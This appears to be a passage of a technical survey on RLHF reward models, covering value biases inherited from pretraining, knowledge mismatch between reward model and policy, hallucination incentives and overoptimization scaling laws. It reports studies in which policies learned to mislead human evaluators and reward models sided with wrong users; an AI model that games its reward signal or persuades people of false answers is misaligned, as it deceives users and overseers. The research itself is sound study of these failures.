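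Most of the reward models in the search also gave higher scores to common English words, a possible effect of pretraining that is unrelated to values. Positive words tend to be common, but the effect remained in five of the ten models for the "greatest thing" question after the researchers controlled for sentiment. They suspect it comes from the base model, which learns word frequency by predicting text.

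### Agency and communion

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) measured values more systematically by combining token search with validated word lists from psychology. Their main list, the Big Two, sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). They used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst, and recorded the median rank that each of ten reward models gave to each group of words.

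On questions about the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on questions about the worst thing, which rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that each family gives certain words high scores regardless of the question.

The differences had a Cohen's $d$ of 0.40 to 0.43. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups:

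$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If both groups follow a bell curve, a $d$ of 0.4 means that a random value from the higher group is higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time. So the families differ on average but overlap a lot. Among their ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words. Llama-based models therefore also favored communion among these tokens, but less strongly.

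A second word list, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. On positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words of authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words of care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models also ranked the words higher when the question asked for the worst thing. Those scores may partly reflect a general tendency to score certain words highly, so the results for agency and communion are stronger evidence.

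Among the ten models, the effects of size and family are hard to separate. Four are based on Gemma and six on Llama, and three of the Gemma models have 27 billion parameters while no Llama model has more than 8 billion. Several models also come from the same developers, which further complicates the comparison.

### Tracing the difference to word probabilities

If reward models inherit these leanings, the language models they started from should have them too. Christian and colleagues measured the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assigned to 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies. On positive questions, Llama ranked agency nouns higher and Gemma ranked communion nouns higher, and the pattern reversed on negative questions. This held for both the instruct and base models.

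Most reward models no longer have the unembedding that their starting checkpoint uses to produce word probabilities. So if the same leaning appears in both the checkpoint's word probabilities and the reward scores, it probably comes from the layers the two models share.

The researchers also wanted to search the whole vocabulary for differences between the two language models instead of checking only the words on their lists. They used the relation behind POLAR and treated Llama as if it were Gemma after reinforcement learning. A token's implied reward then rises with the log ratio $\log(q/p)$, where $p$ is Gemma's probability for the token and $q$ is Llama's. The raw ratio has a practical problem, because it can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever produce. A token with probability $10^{-12}$ in Gemma and $10^{-8}$ in Llama has a log ratio of 9.2, far above that of any plausible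 answer. The researchers therefore multiplied the log ratio by the token's average probability, which gives the mixture-weighted log-ratio (MWLR):

$$\text{MWLR} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$$

The junk token now scores about 0.00000005. A word that goes from 10% in Gemma to 60% in Llama scores $0.35 \times 1.79$, or about 0.63.

To check that MWLR finds real changes in values, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer such questions with one of ten words, including "respect", "duty" and "obedience". When they compared this copy with the original, those ten words were the ten that MWLR ranked highest.

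In a comparison of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B on the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" had the highest MWLR of the 85,517 shared tokens, at 0.50, and "Love" had the second lowest, at −0.39. "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model (2 to 27 billion parameters) with a Llama 3 chat model (1 to 70 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. This makes it less likely that the reward model results were only an effect of size, although the test uses a single question.

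### Training from different checkpoints on the same data

The most direct evidence comes from Christian and colleagues' own training runs. They started reward models from Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B Instruct and used the same data, Bradley-Terry loss and settings for both. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from Skywork, and the others used between 13,000 and 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the saved versions.

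The gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved version and narrowed over the next few. It stabilized about a third of the way through training without closing. While the gap narrowed, each model's scores moved toward the other's. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision".

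| Reward models compared | Preference pairs | Gap in agency and communion at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still present |
| Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B | 106,000 | Largely reduced |
| Qwen2.5 3B and either of the other two | Up to 106,000 | Still present |
| GRM models based on Llama and Gemma | Over 630,000, with a regularizer | Still large |

The number of pairs mattered, but their source made little difference. The researchers estimate that it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the difference between Llama and Gemma, compared with about 7,000 pairs in HelpSteer2 and 26 million used for Skywork-Reward-V2. This suggests that the starting model's values will probably survive training on a small labelled set, while millions of pairs may be enough to remove this difference.

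The Qwen results are a reason not to rely on that threshold. The Qwen-based reward model leaned toward communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its distance from the others did not narrow during training but seemed to widen. The amount of data needed may depend on the starting model or on how the preference data treats the value in question.

Unlike the other models' developers, the GRM developers kept the unembedding and added a regularizer, a loss term that preserves the model's ability to generate text. The regularizer may also preserve the model's leanings, but this is only a plausible explanation, because Christian and colleagues did not train a pair of models with and without it. If it is right, the language-modelling loss that Anthropic added in 2021 to protect its reward models could have had a similar side effect.

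### Why preference pairs may leave values alone

*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests why ordinary preference data might not change a language model's values much. It tracked models' stances through post-training and found that supervised fine-tuning set them, while preference optimization on widely used datasets barely changed them. The two answers in a typical pair expressed similar values, so choosing between them taught the model little about values. Preference optimization could override the earlier stances when it used synthetic pairs whose answers differed sharply in values.

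That study concerned policies, but the same reasoning should apply to a reward model. If the pairs mostly contrast a correct answer with a wrong one, or a clear answer with a muddled one, the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't push the model to change how it ranks freedom and love. A developer who wants a particular value could then instill it more effectively with a few thousand pairs that differ in that value than with a much larger set of general pairs. None of these studies tested this on a reward model.

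*Value Drifts* also complicates the claim that the bias begins in pretraining. Christian and colleagues found the leaning in base models' word probabilities, which supports that claim. But all their own reward models started from instruct versions, so the experiments can't show how much of the final gap comes from the base model and how much from the company's post-training. Training reward models from the two base checkpoints would help separate the two.

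### Limits of the word tests

Reward models are trained on pairs of sentences and paragraphs, not one-word answers, so some of these results look like extrapolation. After training on the Skywork pairs, the Qwen-based model's highest-scoring token was "ERCHANTABILITY", a piece of a word found in software licenses, and the Llama-based model's was "groot". Median ranks over many words are less sensitive to such oddities. The 2025 study also searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, using an optimization method borrowed from jailbreaking research, and found similar patterns. These results still don't show that a reward model would prefer one paragraph of career advice over another because it stresses independence.

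Christian and colleagues trained small models with low-rank adapters, which leave the inherited weights fixed. This may keep the reward model closer to its starting point than full fine-tuning would. If so, the experiments overstate how long the bias lasts, but this is an inference, because they did not compare the two methods. They also used only the "greatest thing" question to follow the models during training, and compared only one trained model for each combination of starting model and data.

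The experiments covered Llama and Gemma in detail and Qwen only as an exploratory addition. Other value dimensions could be easier or harder to shift than agency and communion. The researchers say that removing biases along many dimensions at once may take more data than removing them along one.

### Differences between pretraining runs of the same model

Llama and Gemma differ in data, architecture and post-training, so comparing them can't show how small a difference in pretraining is enough to affect a reward model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) at Google isolated a much smaller difference. They pretrained the T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of text the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model on preference data with five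 more seeds, which gave 25 reward models per task at each size.

The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs like the training data. At 3 billion parameters, their accuracy on summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed much more when picking the best of many new answers. The table gives the share of prompts on which two reward models chose the same answer out of 16, where chance agreement is about 6%.

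| Reward model size | Summaries, same pretraining seed | Summaries, different pretraining seeds | Assistant answers, same pretraining seed | Assistant answers, different pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 220M | 69.5% | 44.7% | 62.0% | 40.6% |
| 770M | 65.1% | 39.4% | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| 3B | 56.7% | 40.0% | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often than those from different runs in every case. The gap was smaller at 3 billion parameters, mainly because models from the same run agreed less. The labelled data and fine-tuning recipe were the same throughout, so the reward models' judgements of unfamiliar answers depended partly on their starting weights.

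This result matters for how developers check for overoptimization. Bai and colleagues trained one reward model to drive reinforcement learning and another, on separate data, to evaluate the resulting policy. Both reward models had the same pretraining, and Eisenstein and colleagues argue that such a check may understate overoptimization because the two models tend to make the same mistakes. A reward model from a different pretraining run would provide a better check.

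The seed result also means that some of the difference between any two reward models is due to chance. But chance alone would not explain why Llama models lean toward "freedom" at every size from 1 to 70 billion parameters.

### Leanings in longer answers

Malik and colleagues compared how reward models rank ordinary answers, rather than single words, from different language models, and found that reward models slightly favored answers from their own model family. Reward models based on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than Llama- and Qwen-based reward models did, and the same held for the other two families. The pattern remained when they separated the reward models by preference data, though the data also had an effect, with models trained on Tulu's preference pairs ranking Tulu's answers higher than models trained on Skywork's did.

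Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, looked for a related effect in five reward models. For 4,800 answers, they measured how much more likely each answer was under one language model than under a panel of nine others, and correlated that with the reward score. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, equivalent to about 1% of the variation in score ranks. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The averages don't show whether reward models favor the particular model they started from.

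Their other tests help separate inherited traits from learned ones, because three of the five reward models came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project and were trained with the same data and method. A fourth, from Malik and colleagues, started from the same Llama size and version as one of the Skywork models but was trained on different data. The first column of figures shows how often a reward model switched to a wrong answer the user suggested, on questions it otherwise got right. The second shows the correlation between the confidence level (low, medium or high) in the statement a reward model scored highest and whether the model could identify the right answer.

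| Reward model | Sides with a wrong user | Confidence matches correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 0.35 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 24% | 0.18 |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% | 0.07 |
| Malik and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% | 0.27 |

The two Llama-based models differ by 27 points on agreeing with a wrong user, while the two 8B Skywork models differ by only 7, so training data and method seem to matter more for this trait than the base model's family. On confidence, the two Llama-based models are closer to each other than either is to the Qwen-based ones, which is consistent with reward models inheriting this trait from their starting checkpoints. Four models are too few to settle either point, but the results suggest that a starting checkpoint influences some traits more than others.

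Standard benchmarks won't reliably reveal these traits. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) tested reward models on bias, safety, morality and ethical reasoning, and found that benchmark scores only inconsistently tracked how the models behaved. Some models avoided certain stereotypes and reinforced others, which an average bias score can hide.

### Whether the differences reach a trained policy

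Christian and colleagues write that the bias shows up in the behavior of language models trained against these reward models, but they did not train any policy. Their evidence is the reward models' top-scoring words. The claim is reasonable in principle. Under the formula for the optimal policy with a drift penalty, when $\beta$ is 0.25, a difference of 0.5 between two answers' scores multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. Small but consistent differences in score could therefore change a policy noticeably.

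The policy also inherits leanings from its starting checkpoint, and the drift penalty keeps it near them. If a developer starts both models from Llama, the policy might already lean toward agency and the reward model might reinforce that leaning. That would be a drawback of matching the two models' lineage, which Malik and colleagues' PPO results otherwise support.

Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against five reward models with different pretraining seeds. When the task was to write assistant answers, policies trained against three of the reward models wrote about half of their responses as lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Policies trained against the other two wrote fewer lists. Averaging all five models' scores did not prevent the overuse of lists. These results suggest that differences from pretraining can affect a policy's style, although some of the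 variation could come from the reinforcement learning runs themselves.

The closest study of values in trained policies is Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*. They gave models scenes in which someone must comment on something such as a friend's disappointing cake, and used a psychological model of polite speech to estimate how much weight the answers gave to being informative and to being kind. They trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two preference datasets, using DPO and PPO. Most of the change came in the first quarter of training, and the differences between the two models persisted. Qwen's answers gave more weight to being informative than Llama's for every combination of dataset and training method.

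All the PPO runs used the same reward model, ArmoRM, so those lasting differences come from the policies' starting checkpoints. The policies did converge on one measure, which estimates from 0 to 1 how much the speaker wants to appear informative rather than kind. Under PPO, all four policies ended near 0.7, while under DPO, which uses no reward model, Qwen went almost to 1 and Llama stayed lower. The shared reward model may have moved the PPO policies toward the balance it rewards, though other differences between PPO and DPO could also explain the result.

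A direct test would be to train copies of one policy against two reward models that differ only in their starting checkpoint, then ask both policies the same value questions. Christian and colleagues have published the weights of the reward models from their controlled runs. These models have only 2 to 3 billion parameters each, so the experiment would take fairly little compute.

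## The argument that a reward model should know what its policy knows

A reward model inherits factual knowledge as well as values from its starting checkpoint. Language models acquire most of their factual knowledge in pretraining, and training on preference pairs probably adds little. Meta gave this as its reason for starting Llama 2's reward models from chat checkpoints, and it is also the main theoretical argument for making a reward model at least as large as its policy. In this argument, a model "knows" a fact if it can reliably tell a true statement of it from a false one, and a knowledge mismatch is a gap between what the reward model knows and what the policy knows.

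### The steps of the argument

1. Many prompts ask for facts. The developer wants the policy to answer correctly when it can and to admit it when it can't.
2. A standard reward model sees only the prompt and the answer, so it can check a claim only if it knows the relevant fact.
3. A reward model that doesn't know the fact still has to output a score. The score then depends on whatever went with good answers in its training data, such as a confident tone, fluent prose or specific detail.
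4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more common, and a policy can write confident, detailed prose about things it knows nothing about.
5. The policy therefore learns to make confident claims whether or not it knows them. If the reward model has instead learned to distrust answers on some topic, the policy learns to hedge there even when it knows the answer.

A developer who accepts these steps should choose a reward model that knows at least as much as the policy.

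The third step, that a reward model falls back on tone when it can't check the facts, most needs evidence. *Epistemic Traps* (2026), a mathematical account of hallucination, assumes this step. In its model, the policy chooses between a truthful answer and a fluent false one, and treats fluency and accuracy as one quality. If the policy expects a fluent false answer to earn reward with probability $\theta$, it expects a truthful one to earn reward with probability $1-\theta$. Each reward for a fluent falsehood therefore also makes the policy expect less reward for telling the truth. This shows how the harm could arise, but it doesn't measure how often reward models prefer fluent falsehoods. They sometimes do, as Bai and colleagues' reward model did on the question about American elections.

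### Where the argument comes from

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a closely related argument in a 2023 talk on reinforcement learning and truthfulness. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, he described fine-tuning as teaching a model what to do with facts it already has from pretraining. If a training question is about the genre of *Star Wars* and the model already knows the answer, it learns to give correct answers. If the question is about the title of the Han Solo spin-off film and the model has never come across it, the model learns to produce a title without knowing one. The people who write training answers usually can't tell which case applies.

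Schulman's mismatch was between the model and whoever writes its training answers, and in this account he doesn't apply it to reward models. He presented reinforcement learning as part of the remedy, because a policy that writes its own answers and has them scored can learn where its knowledge ends. But he also noted that scores from a reward model trained on rankings don't clearly show how much better one answer is than another, and that labelers often lack the information to verify a claim. He said RLHF therefore rewards "what's convincing, what sounds right". In another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as a chain of approximations, each of which can widen the gap between the desired result and the actual one.

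The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg restated and extended the argument in an online essay, *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He points out that a weaker model trained to copy a stronger one's answers can learn to make things up where the stronger one knew more, and may learn to decline questions that it could have answered but the stronger one couldn't. He suggests a high score for a correct answer, a medium-low score for declining and a strongly negative score for a wrong answer, though he warns that this is hard to get right.

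Meta applied the idea to the reward model later in 2023. Its Llama 2 paper discusses the possible mismatch in a few sentences and reports no experiment on it. The reasoning also doesn't explain why Meta chose a chat checkpoint over a base model of the same size, since both had the same pretraining. Meta also fine-tuned its smaller chat models on the best answers from its 70B model, which presumably knew more than they did, so Schulman's version of the mismatch remained.

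### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A correct answer is worth +1, a wrong answer −4, and declining to answer 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, its average value is

$$p - 4(1-p) = 5p - 4$$

This is positive only when $p$ is above 0.8. An ideal policy therefore answers when it is more than 80% sure and declines otherwise.

Now suppose the reward model can't check the answers and scores each one by how often similar answers in its training data were right.

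| | Policy's chance of being right | Reward model's estimate | Reward paid | True value | What the policy learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a confident tone | 30% | 90% | +0.5 | −2.5 | To answer when it should decline |
| Answer on a distrusted topic | 95% | 60% | −1.0 | +0.75 | To decline when it should answer |

In the first row, 90% of the confident answers in the reward model's training data were right, so the reward model gives any confident answer a reward of 5 × 0.9 − 4 = +0.5. The policy gets the same reward whether it is 30% sure or 3% sure, so training doesn't push it to be more careful. In the second row, only 60% of the training answers on the topic were right, perhaps because weaker models wrote them. The policy knows the topic well but loses a point for every confident answer.

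A wrongly encouraged answer loses 2.5 points compared with declining, while a wrongly discouraged one gives up 0.75. These scores are invented, but most developers would probably agree that a confident falsehood is worse than an unnecessary "I don't know".

### Why a reward model may know more than its policy

Now suppose that the reward model knows every answer and gives +1 for each correct answer and −4 for each wrong one. On questions that the policy gets right 30% of the time, answering earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−4) = −2.5 on average, so the policy learns to decline. On questions that it gets right 95% of the time, answering earns 0.95 − 0.20 = +0.75, so it learns to answer. These averages are the true values of answering. The policy doesn't need to know what the reward model knows, because the average reward over many similar questions reflects the policy's own success rate.

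The policy needs some way to tell the two kinds of question apart. Schulman said that language models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer, at least to simple questions.

A reward model with exactly the same knowledge as the policy would also give the right rewards on average, as long as its estimates were accurate. So the argument supports using a reward model with at least as much knowledge as the policy, but it gives no reason to use the same checkpoint. For factual knowledge, a larger model from another developer would work just as well.

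This harmlessness depends on the scoring. If wrong answers and refusals both earn 0 and correct answers earn 1, a guess that is right 30% of the time earns 0.3 on average, so even a reward model that knows every answer trains the policy to guess. *Beyond Binary Rewards* makes the same criticism of reinforcement learning for reasoning, where the reward usually depends only on whether the answer is correct. Such rewards often make a model's confidence less accurate and lead to more wrong answers in other domains. The paper proposes having the model state a numerical confidence and adding a Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). For a model that is right 30% of the time, the average penalty is 0.21 if it says 30% and 0.57 if it says 90%.

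*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme close to the invented one, rewarding correct answers, penalizing false ones and treating "I don't know" as acceptable when the model is uncertain. It describes the same two harms as the example. Training for accuracy alone often increases hallucination, and training a model to abstain can make it too cautious.

### When the labels don't reward accuracy

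A reward model's knowledge also doesn't help if the preference pairs don't train the model to use it. A reward model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss would learn the invented scores if labelers chose a correct answer over a refusal 73% of the time and a refusal over a wrong answer 98% of the time. Labelers who can't check an answer won't reject wrong ones that reliably. If they chose the wrong answer over the refusal half the time, the two would get equal scores, and any guess with a chance of being right would have a higher expected score than a refusal. The reward model might recognize every wrong answer and still learn to score it the same as a refusal.

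Meta's tests of its Llama 2 reward models show that a developer can't get a good reward model just by choosing a knowledgeable one. GPT-4, which almost certainly knew more than any Llama 2 model, picked the same answer as Meta's annotators in 58.6% of the helpfulness pairs, while Meta's own helpfulness reward model matched them in 63.2%. This doesn't rule out that knowledge helps, because GPT-4 had no training on Meta's annotations.

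### The objection about shared blind spots

If the policy and reward model come from the same checkpoint, they probably share its mistakes. Suppose both learned the same wrong date for a battle in pretraining and give it a 95% probability of being right. If a right answer is worth +1 and a wrong one −4, the reward model scores the wrong date at +0.75, and training makes the policy more likely to give it. A reward model from a different pretraining run might have scored that answer lower. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with pretraining seeds give this concern some support.

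The objection is correct, but a shared mistake does limited damage. The policy would have given the wrong date even without reinforcement learning. Training doesn't correct the error and may make the policy state it more firmly. A reward model that scores tone does more damage, because it encourages the policy to invent new falsehoods on every topic the reward model can't check.

Choosing a different reward model doesn't remove blind spots either, unless that model knows more about the topics. A smaller, unrelated model has its own blind spots, probably more of them, and reinforcement learning will push the policy toward the answers the reward model overrates. The objection is therefore a good argument against insisting on the same checkpoint, but not against using a reward model that knows more than its policy.

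Developers can also check answers against something outside both models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives the policy a full reward if retrieved documents support its answer and none otherwise. On short questions, the policy learned to say "I don't know" when it lacked the knowledge. It gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and 21.7% fewer on GPQA. Its instruction following, mathematics and coding did not get worse, whereas training with a graded reward improved factual accuracy but lowered quality. The argument predicts that a policy will learn to abstain when its scorer has more information than it does, as this scorer did from the documents. The percentages count only wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers the policy gave up by abstaining more often.

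Retrieval requires documents that cover the question. It also makes every score slower and more expensive, which is one reason developers still train reward models to judge facts from memory.

### What reward models do when they don't know

The best evidence on the third step of the argument comes from *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024), a study of how fine-tuned models answer questions that their pretraining didn't prepare them for. Kang and colleagues hypothesize that during fine-tuning the model learns the single guess that minimizes its loss across all unfamiliar examples, and gives roughly that guess whenever it meets another unfamiliar question.

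They first tested this on policies built from Llama 2 7B, using the multiple-choice test MMLU and the trivia questions of TriviaQA. In one experiment, a correct answer earned +2, and a wrong answer or an abstention earned -3. As the questions became less familiar, the policy increasingly guessed at random. In another, abstaining earned 0, with the other rewards unchanged, and the policy abstained more as the questions became less familiar. With these rewards, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only above 60% confidence, and a random guess among four options earns -1.75 on average.

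They then trained Llama 2 7B as a reward model to predict 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Half of the answers to familiar training questions were correct, and they varied only the share of correct answers to unfamiliar questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the reward model's predictions rose toward 1 if all the answers to unfamiliar training questions had been correct, and fell toward 0 if all of them had been wrong.

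This supports a slightly different version of the third step. A reward model falls back on a default when it can't check an answer, but the default doesn't necessarily favor a confident tone. It depends on how labelers rated the training answers that the reward model also couldn't check. In the invented example, those ratings produced the estimates of 90% and 60%.

Kang and colleagues next looked at what this does to a policy that writes longer text. They trained two 7B reward models to score short biographies and summaries of film and book plots. Both trained on answers to the same prompts, but one used answers from GPT-3.5 and the other used answers from Llama 2 7B, its own starting model. An automatic fact-checker labelled the answers, adding 2 points for each true fact and subtracting 3 for each false one. The researchers expected the Llama answers to produce a cautious reward model,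 because Llama tends to be wrong on the topics that a Llama-based reward model can't check. GPT-3.5 has broader knowledge, so its answers include true statements that the reward model has to accept without being able to check them.

The GPT-3.5-trained reward model greatly overestimated the quality of answers about unfamiliar subjects, while the other reward model did not. The table shows the share of facts in the policies' writing that were true after PPO.

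| Policy | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| PPO, reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| PPO, reward model trained on Llama 2 7B's answers | 0.64 | 0.80 |

The two PPO policies wrote about the same number of true facts, but the one trained with the cautious reward model wrote far fewer false ones. When asked about the old puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model described a yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. After training with the cautious reward model, the policy wrote only that the show is a series of short films featuring puppets.

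Kang and colleagues conclude that overestimates do more harm than underestimates. One reason is that reinforcement learning makes overrated answers more common and underrated ones rarer.

These results complicate the advice to start from the policy's checkpoint. Both reward models and the policy began as Llama 2 7B, so they had the same knowledge from pretraining, yet one of the reward models still rewarded false claims. The mismatch that mattered was between that reward model and the model that had written its training answers, which is Schulman's original point applied to a reward model. A developer could follow Meta's advice on checkpoints and still bring the problem back by training on public preference data from stronger models.

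The experiment doesn't fully isolate the cause, however. Answers from Llama 2 7B also resemble the answers the policy writes at the start of PPO, and a reward model usually does better on text like its training text. Training the reward model on Llama's answers while varying only the labels on unfamiliar topics would have separated the effect of caution from that of similarity.

### Why the best reward model differs between policies

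If knowledge mismatch matters, a reward model that suits one policy could fail with another that knows more. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, did find that the best reward model depends on the policy, but they explain it without reference to knowledge. Their explanation rests on reward variance, which measures how widely the scores of a policy's own answers to a prompt $x$ are spread:

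$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\left(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \pi}[r(x,y')]\right)^2\right]$$

If all the answers that the policy is likely to write get nearly the same score, the policy has almost nothing to learn from. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the true reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of these scores at the start of training. When the variance is eight times smaller, this minimum time doubles. The bound doesn't depend on accuracy, so the policy can learn slowly even from a reward model that ranks every pair correctly.

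Another of their proofs shows why the best reward model can change with the policy. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, A and B. One reward model gives a high score only to A, and the other only to B. A policy that sometimes writes A and almost never writes B improves quickly with the first reward model and hardly at all with the second, which gives the same low score to nearly everything it writes. The reverse is true for a policy that sometimes writes B and almost never writes A. So two policies that know the same facts can need different reward models if they tend to write different answers.

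The researchers tested this by training Pythia and Llama 3.2 policies against four public reward models whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the greatest improvement differed between policies. The least accurate one, built on a 2B Gemma model, had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it didn't produce the best result on the researchers' ground-truth measure.

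That standard was the score from ArmoRM, itself a learned reward model. If one of the four had led a policy to make confident false claims, the experiment might not have detected it, because ArmoRM could have given those claims high scores too. Razin and colleagues also didn't measure what any of the models knew, so their results neither support nor contradict the knowledge argument.

The two explanations can fit together. In the invented example, a reward model that scores only tone gives every confident answer +0.5, so its scores for those answers have zero variance. One that knows the facts gives right answers +1 and wrong answers −4. If 30% of the answers are right, the variance is 25 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 5.25. Knowing more than the policy can therefore help a reward model separate the policy's answers, which is what Razin and colleagues found useful. But a reward model's scores can also vary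 widely because of length or formatting, without it knowing any facts.

Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the choice of checkpoint. They started five reward models from the policy's own SFT model, a 2.8B Pythia, and varied the share of training prompts that had pairs of the policy's own answers. The other prompts kept their answers from the public UltraFeedback dataset.

| Share of prompts with the policy's own answers | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
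|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |

All five reward models had the same pretraining as the policy, but training on the policy's answers still doubled the variance and added seven points of accuracy on the text the reward model would score. As in the experiment by Kang and colleagues, starting from the policy's checkpoint didn't make up for training on another model's answers.

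In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct failed to improve a Tulu 3 policy. Knowledge mismatch can't easily explain this result either, because the reward models and the policy descend from the same Llama 3.1 base and should have nearly the same factual knowledge. Low reward variance is one possible cause, but nobody has measured it for those reward models.

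### The closest experiments to a direct test

No known experiment changes only what the reward model knows while holding its size, its training data and the policy fixed. The closest is an accidental one in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which trained policies to answer questions about long stories by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The policies became more convincing without becoming more accurate. A later re-examination of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the reward model was never given the stories. It received only the question, the two answers and the argument, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but had no story to check it against.

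The policy was missing information too. The training code cut each story to a few hundred tokens, and in about 86% to 88% of cases the remaining text wasn't enough to determine the answer. In a rerun of the original setup, the policy gave the same letter about 98% of the time. Its reward rose during training while its accuracy fell slightly.

The researchers then gave both models the full stories, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the other changes but cut the stories again, accuracy barely rose above chance. Having the full story made a large difference, but the experiment doesn't show how much came from the reward model's access to it and how much from the policy's. A run in which only the policy sees the full story would be needed to show what a less informed reward model does. Even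 that run would test the argument only by analogy, because the story is text in the prompt rather than knowledge from pretraining.

The cut-story run also doesn't fit the simplest form of the argument. Unlike with Llama 2, accuracy did not fall as the reward rose, even though the reward model still couldn't see the stories. A reward model that can't check an answer may teach the policy nothing, rather than make it less truthful.

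In the comments on Goldberg's essay, one reader pointed out that in the InstructGPT results, the SFT models hallucinated less than the models trained with RLHF, which seems to contradict the claim that reinforcement learning teaches honesty. Another replied that this held only for the 175B model. That policy was far larger than its reward model, so the pattern fits a knowledge mismatch. But the hallucination ratings covered tasks whose answers should come from text in the prompt, so missing facts are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A small reward model may also be worse at detecting when an answer departs from the text it was given.

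## Experiments on reward model size relative to the policy

If a reward model does harm once it has less knowledge than its policy, results should get worse when the reward model is smaller than the policy. Size is only a rough proxy for knowledge, but it is easy to vary. Researchers have trained one policy against reward models of several sizes, and policies of several sizes against one reward model.

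### Reward models from 3 million to 3 billion parameters

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured overoptimization with reward models of different sizes. Because this takes far more quality judgments than people could supply, they used the 6B reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" scorer and treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of a policy's answers, and they trained much smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They dropped two even smaller models that barely beat guessing.

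The policy always had 1.2 billion parameters. As PPO pushed it toward higher scores from the small reward model, the gold score rose for a while and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that one formula fitted the gold score for every reward model:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{init})}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting point, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the improvement wears off. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where it equals $\beta d$.

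Reward model size hardly changed $\alpha$, but larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the gold score peaks at 1.36, at a drift of 2.7. If a larger reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the gold score peaks at 1.79, at a drift of 4.5. A larger reward model therefore lets the policy train for longer and reach a higher gold score.

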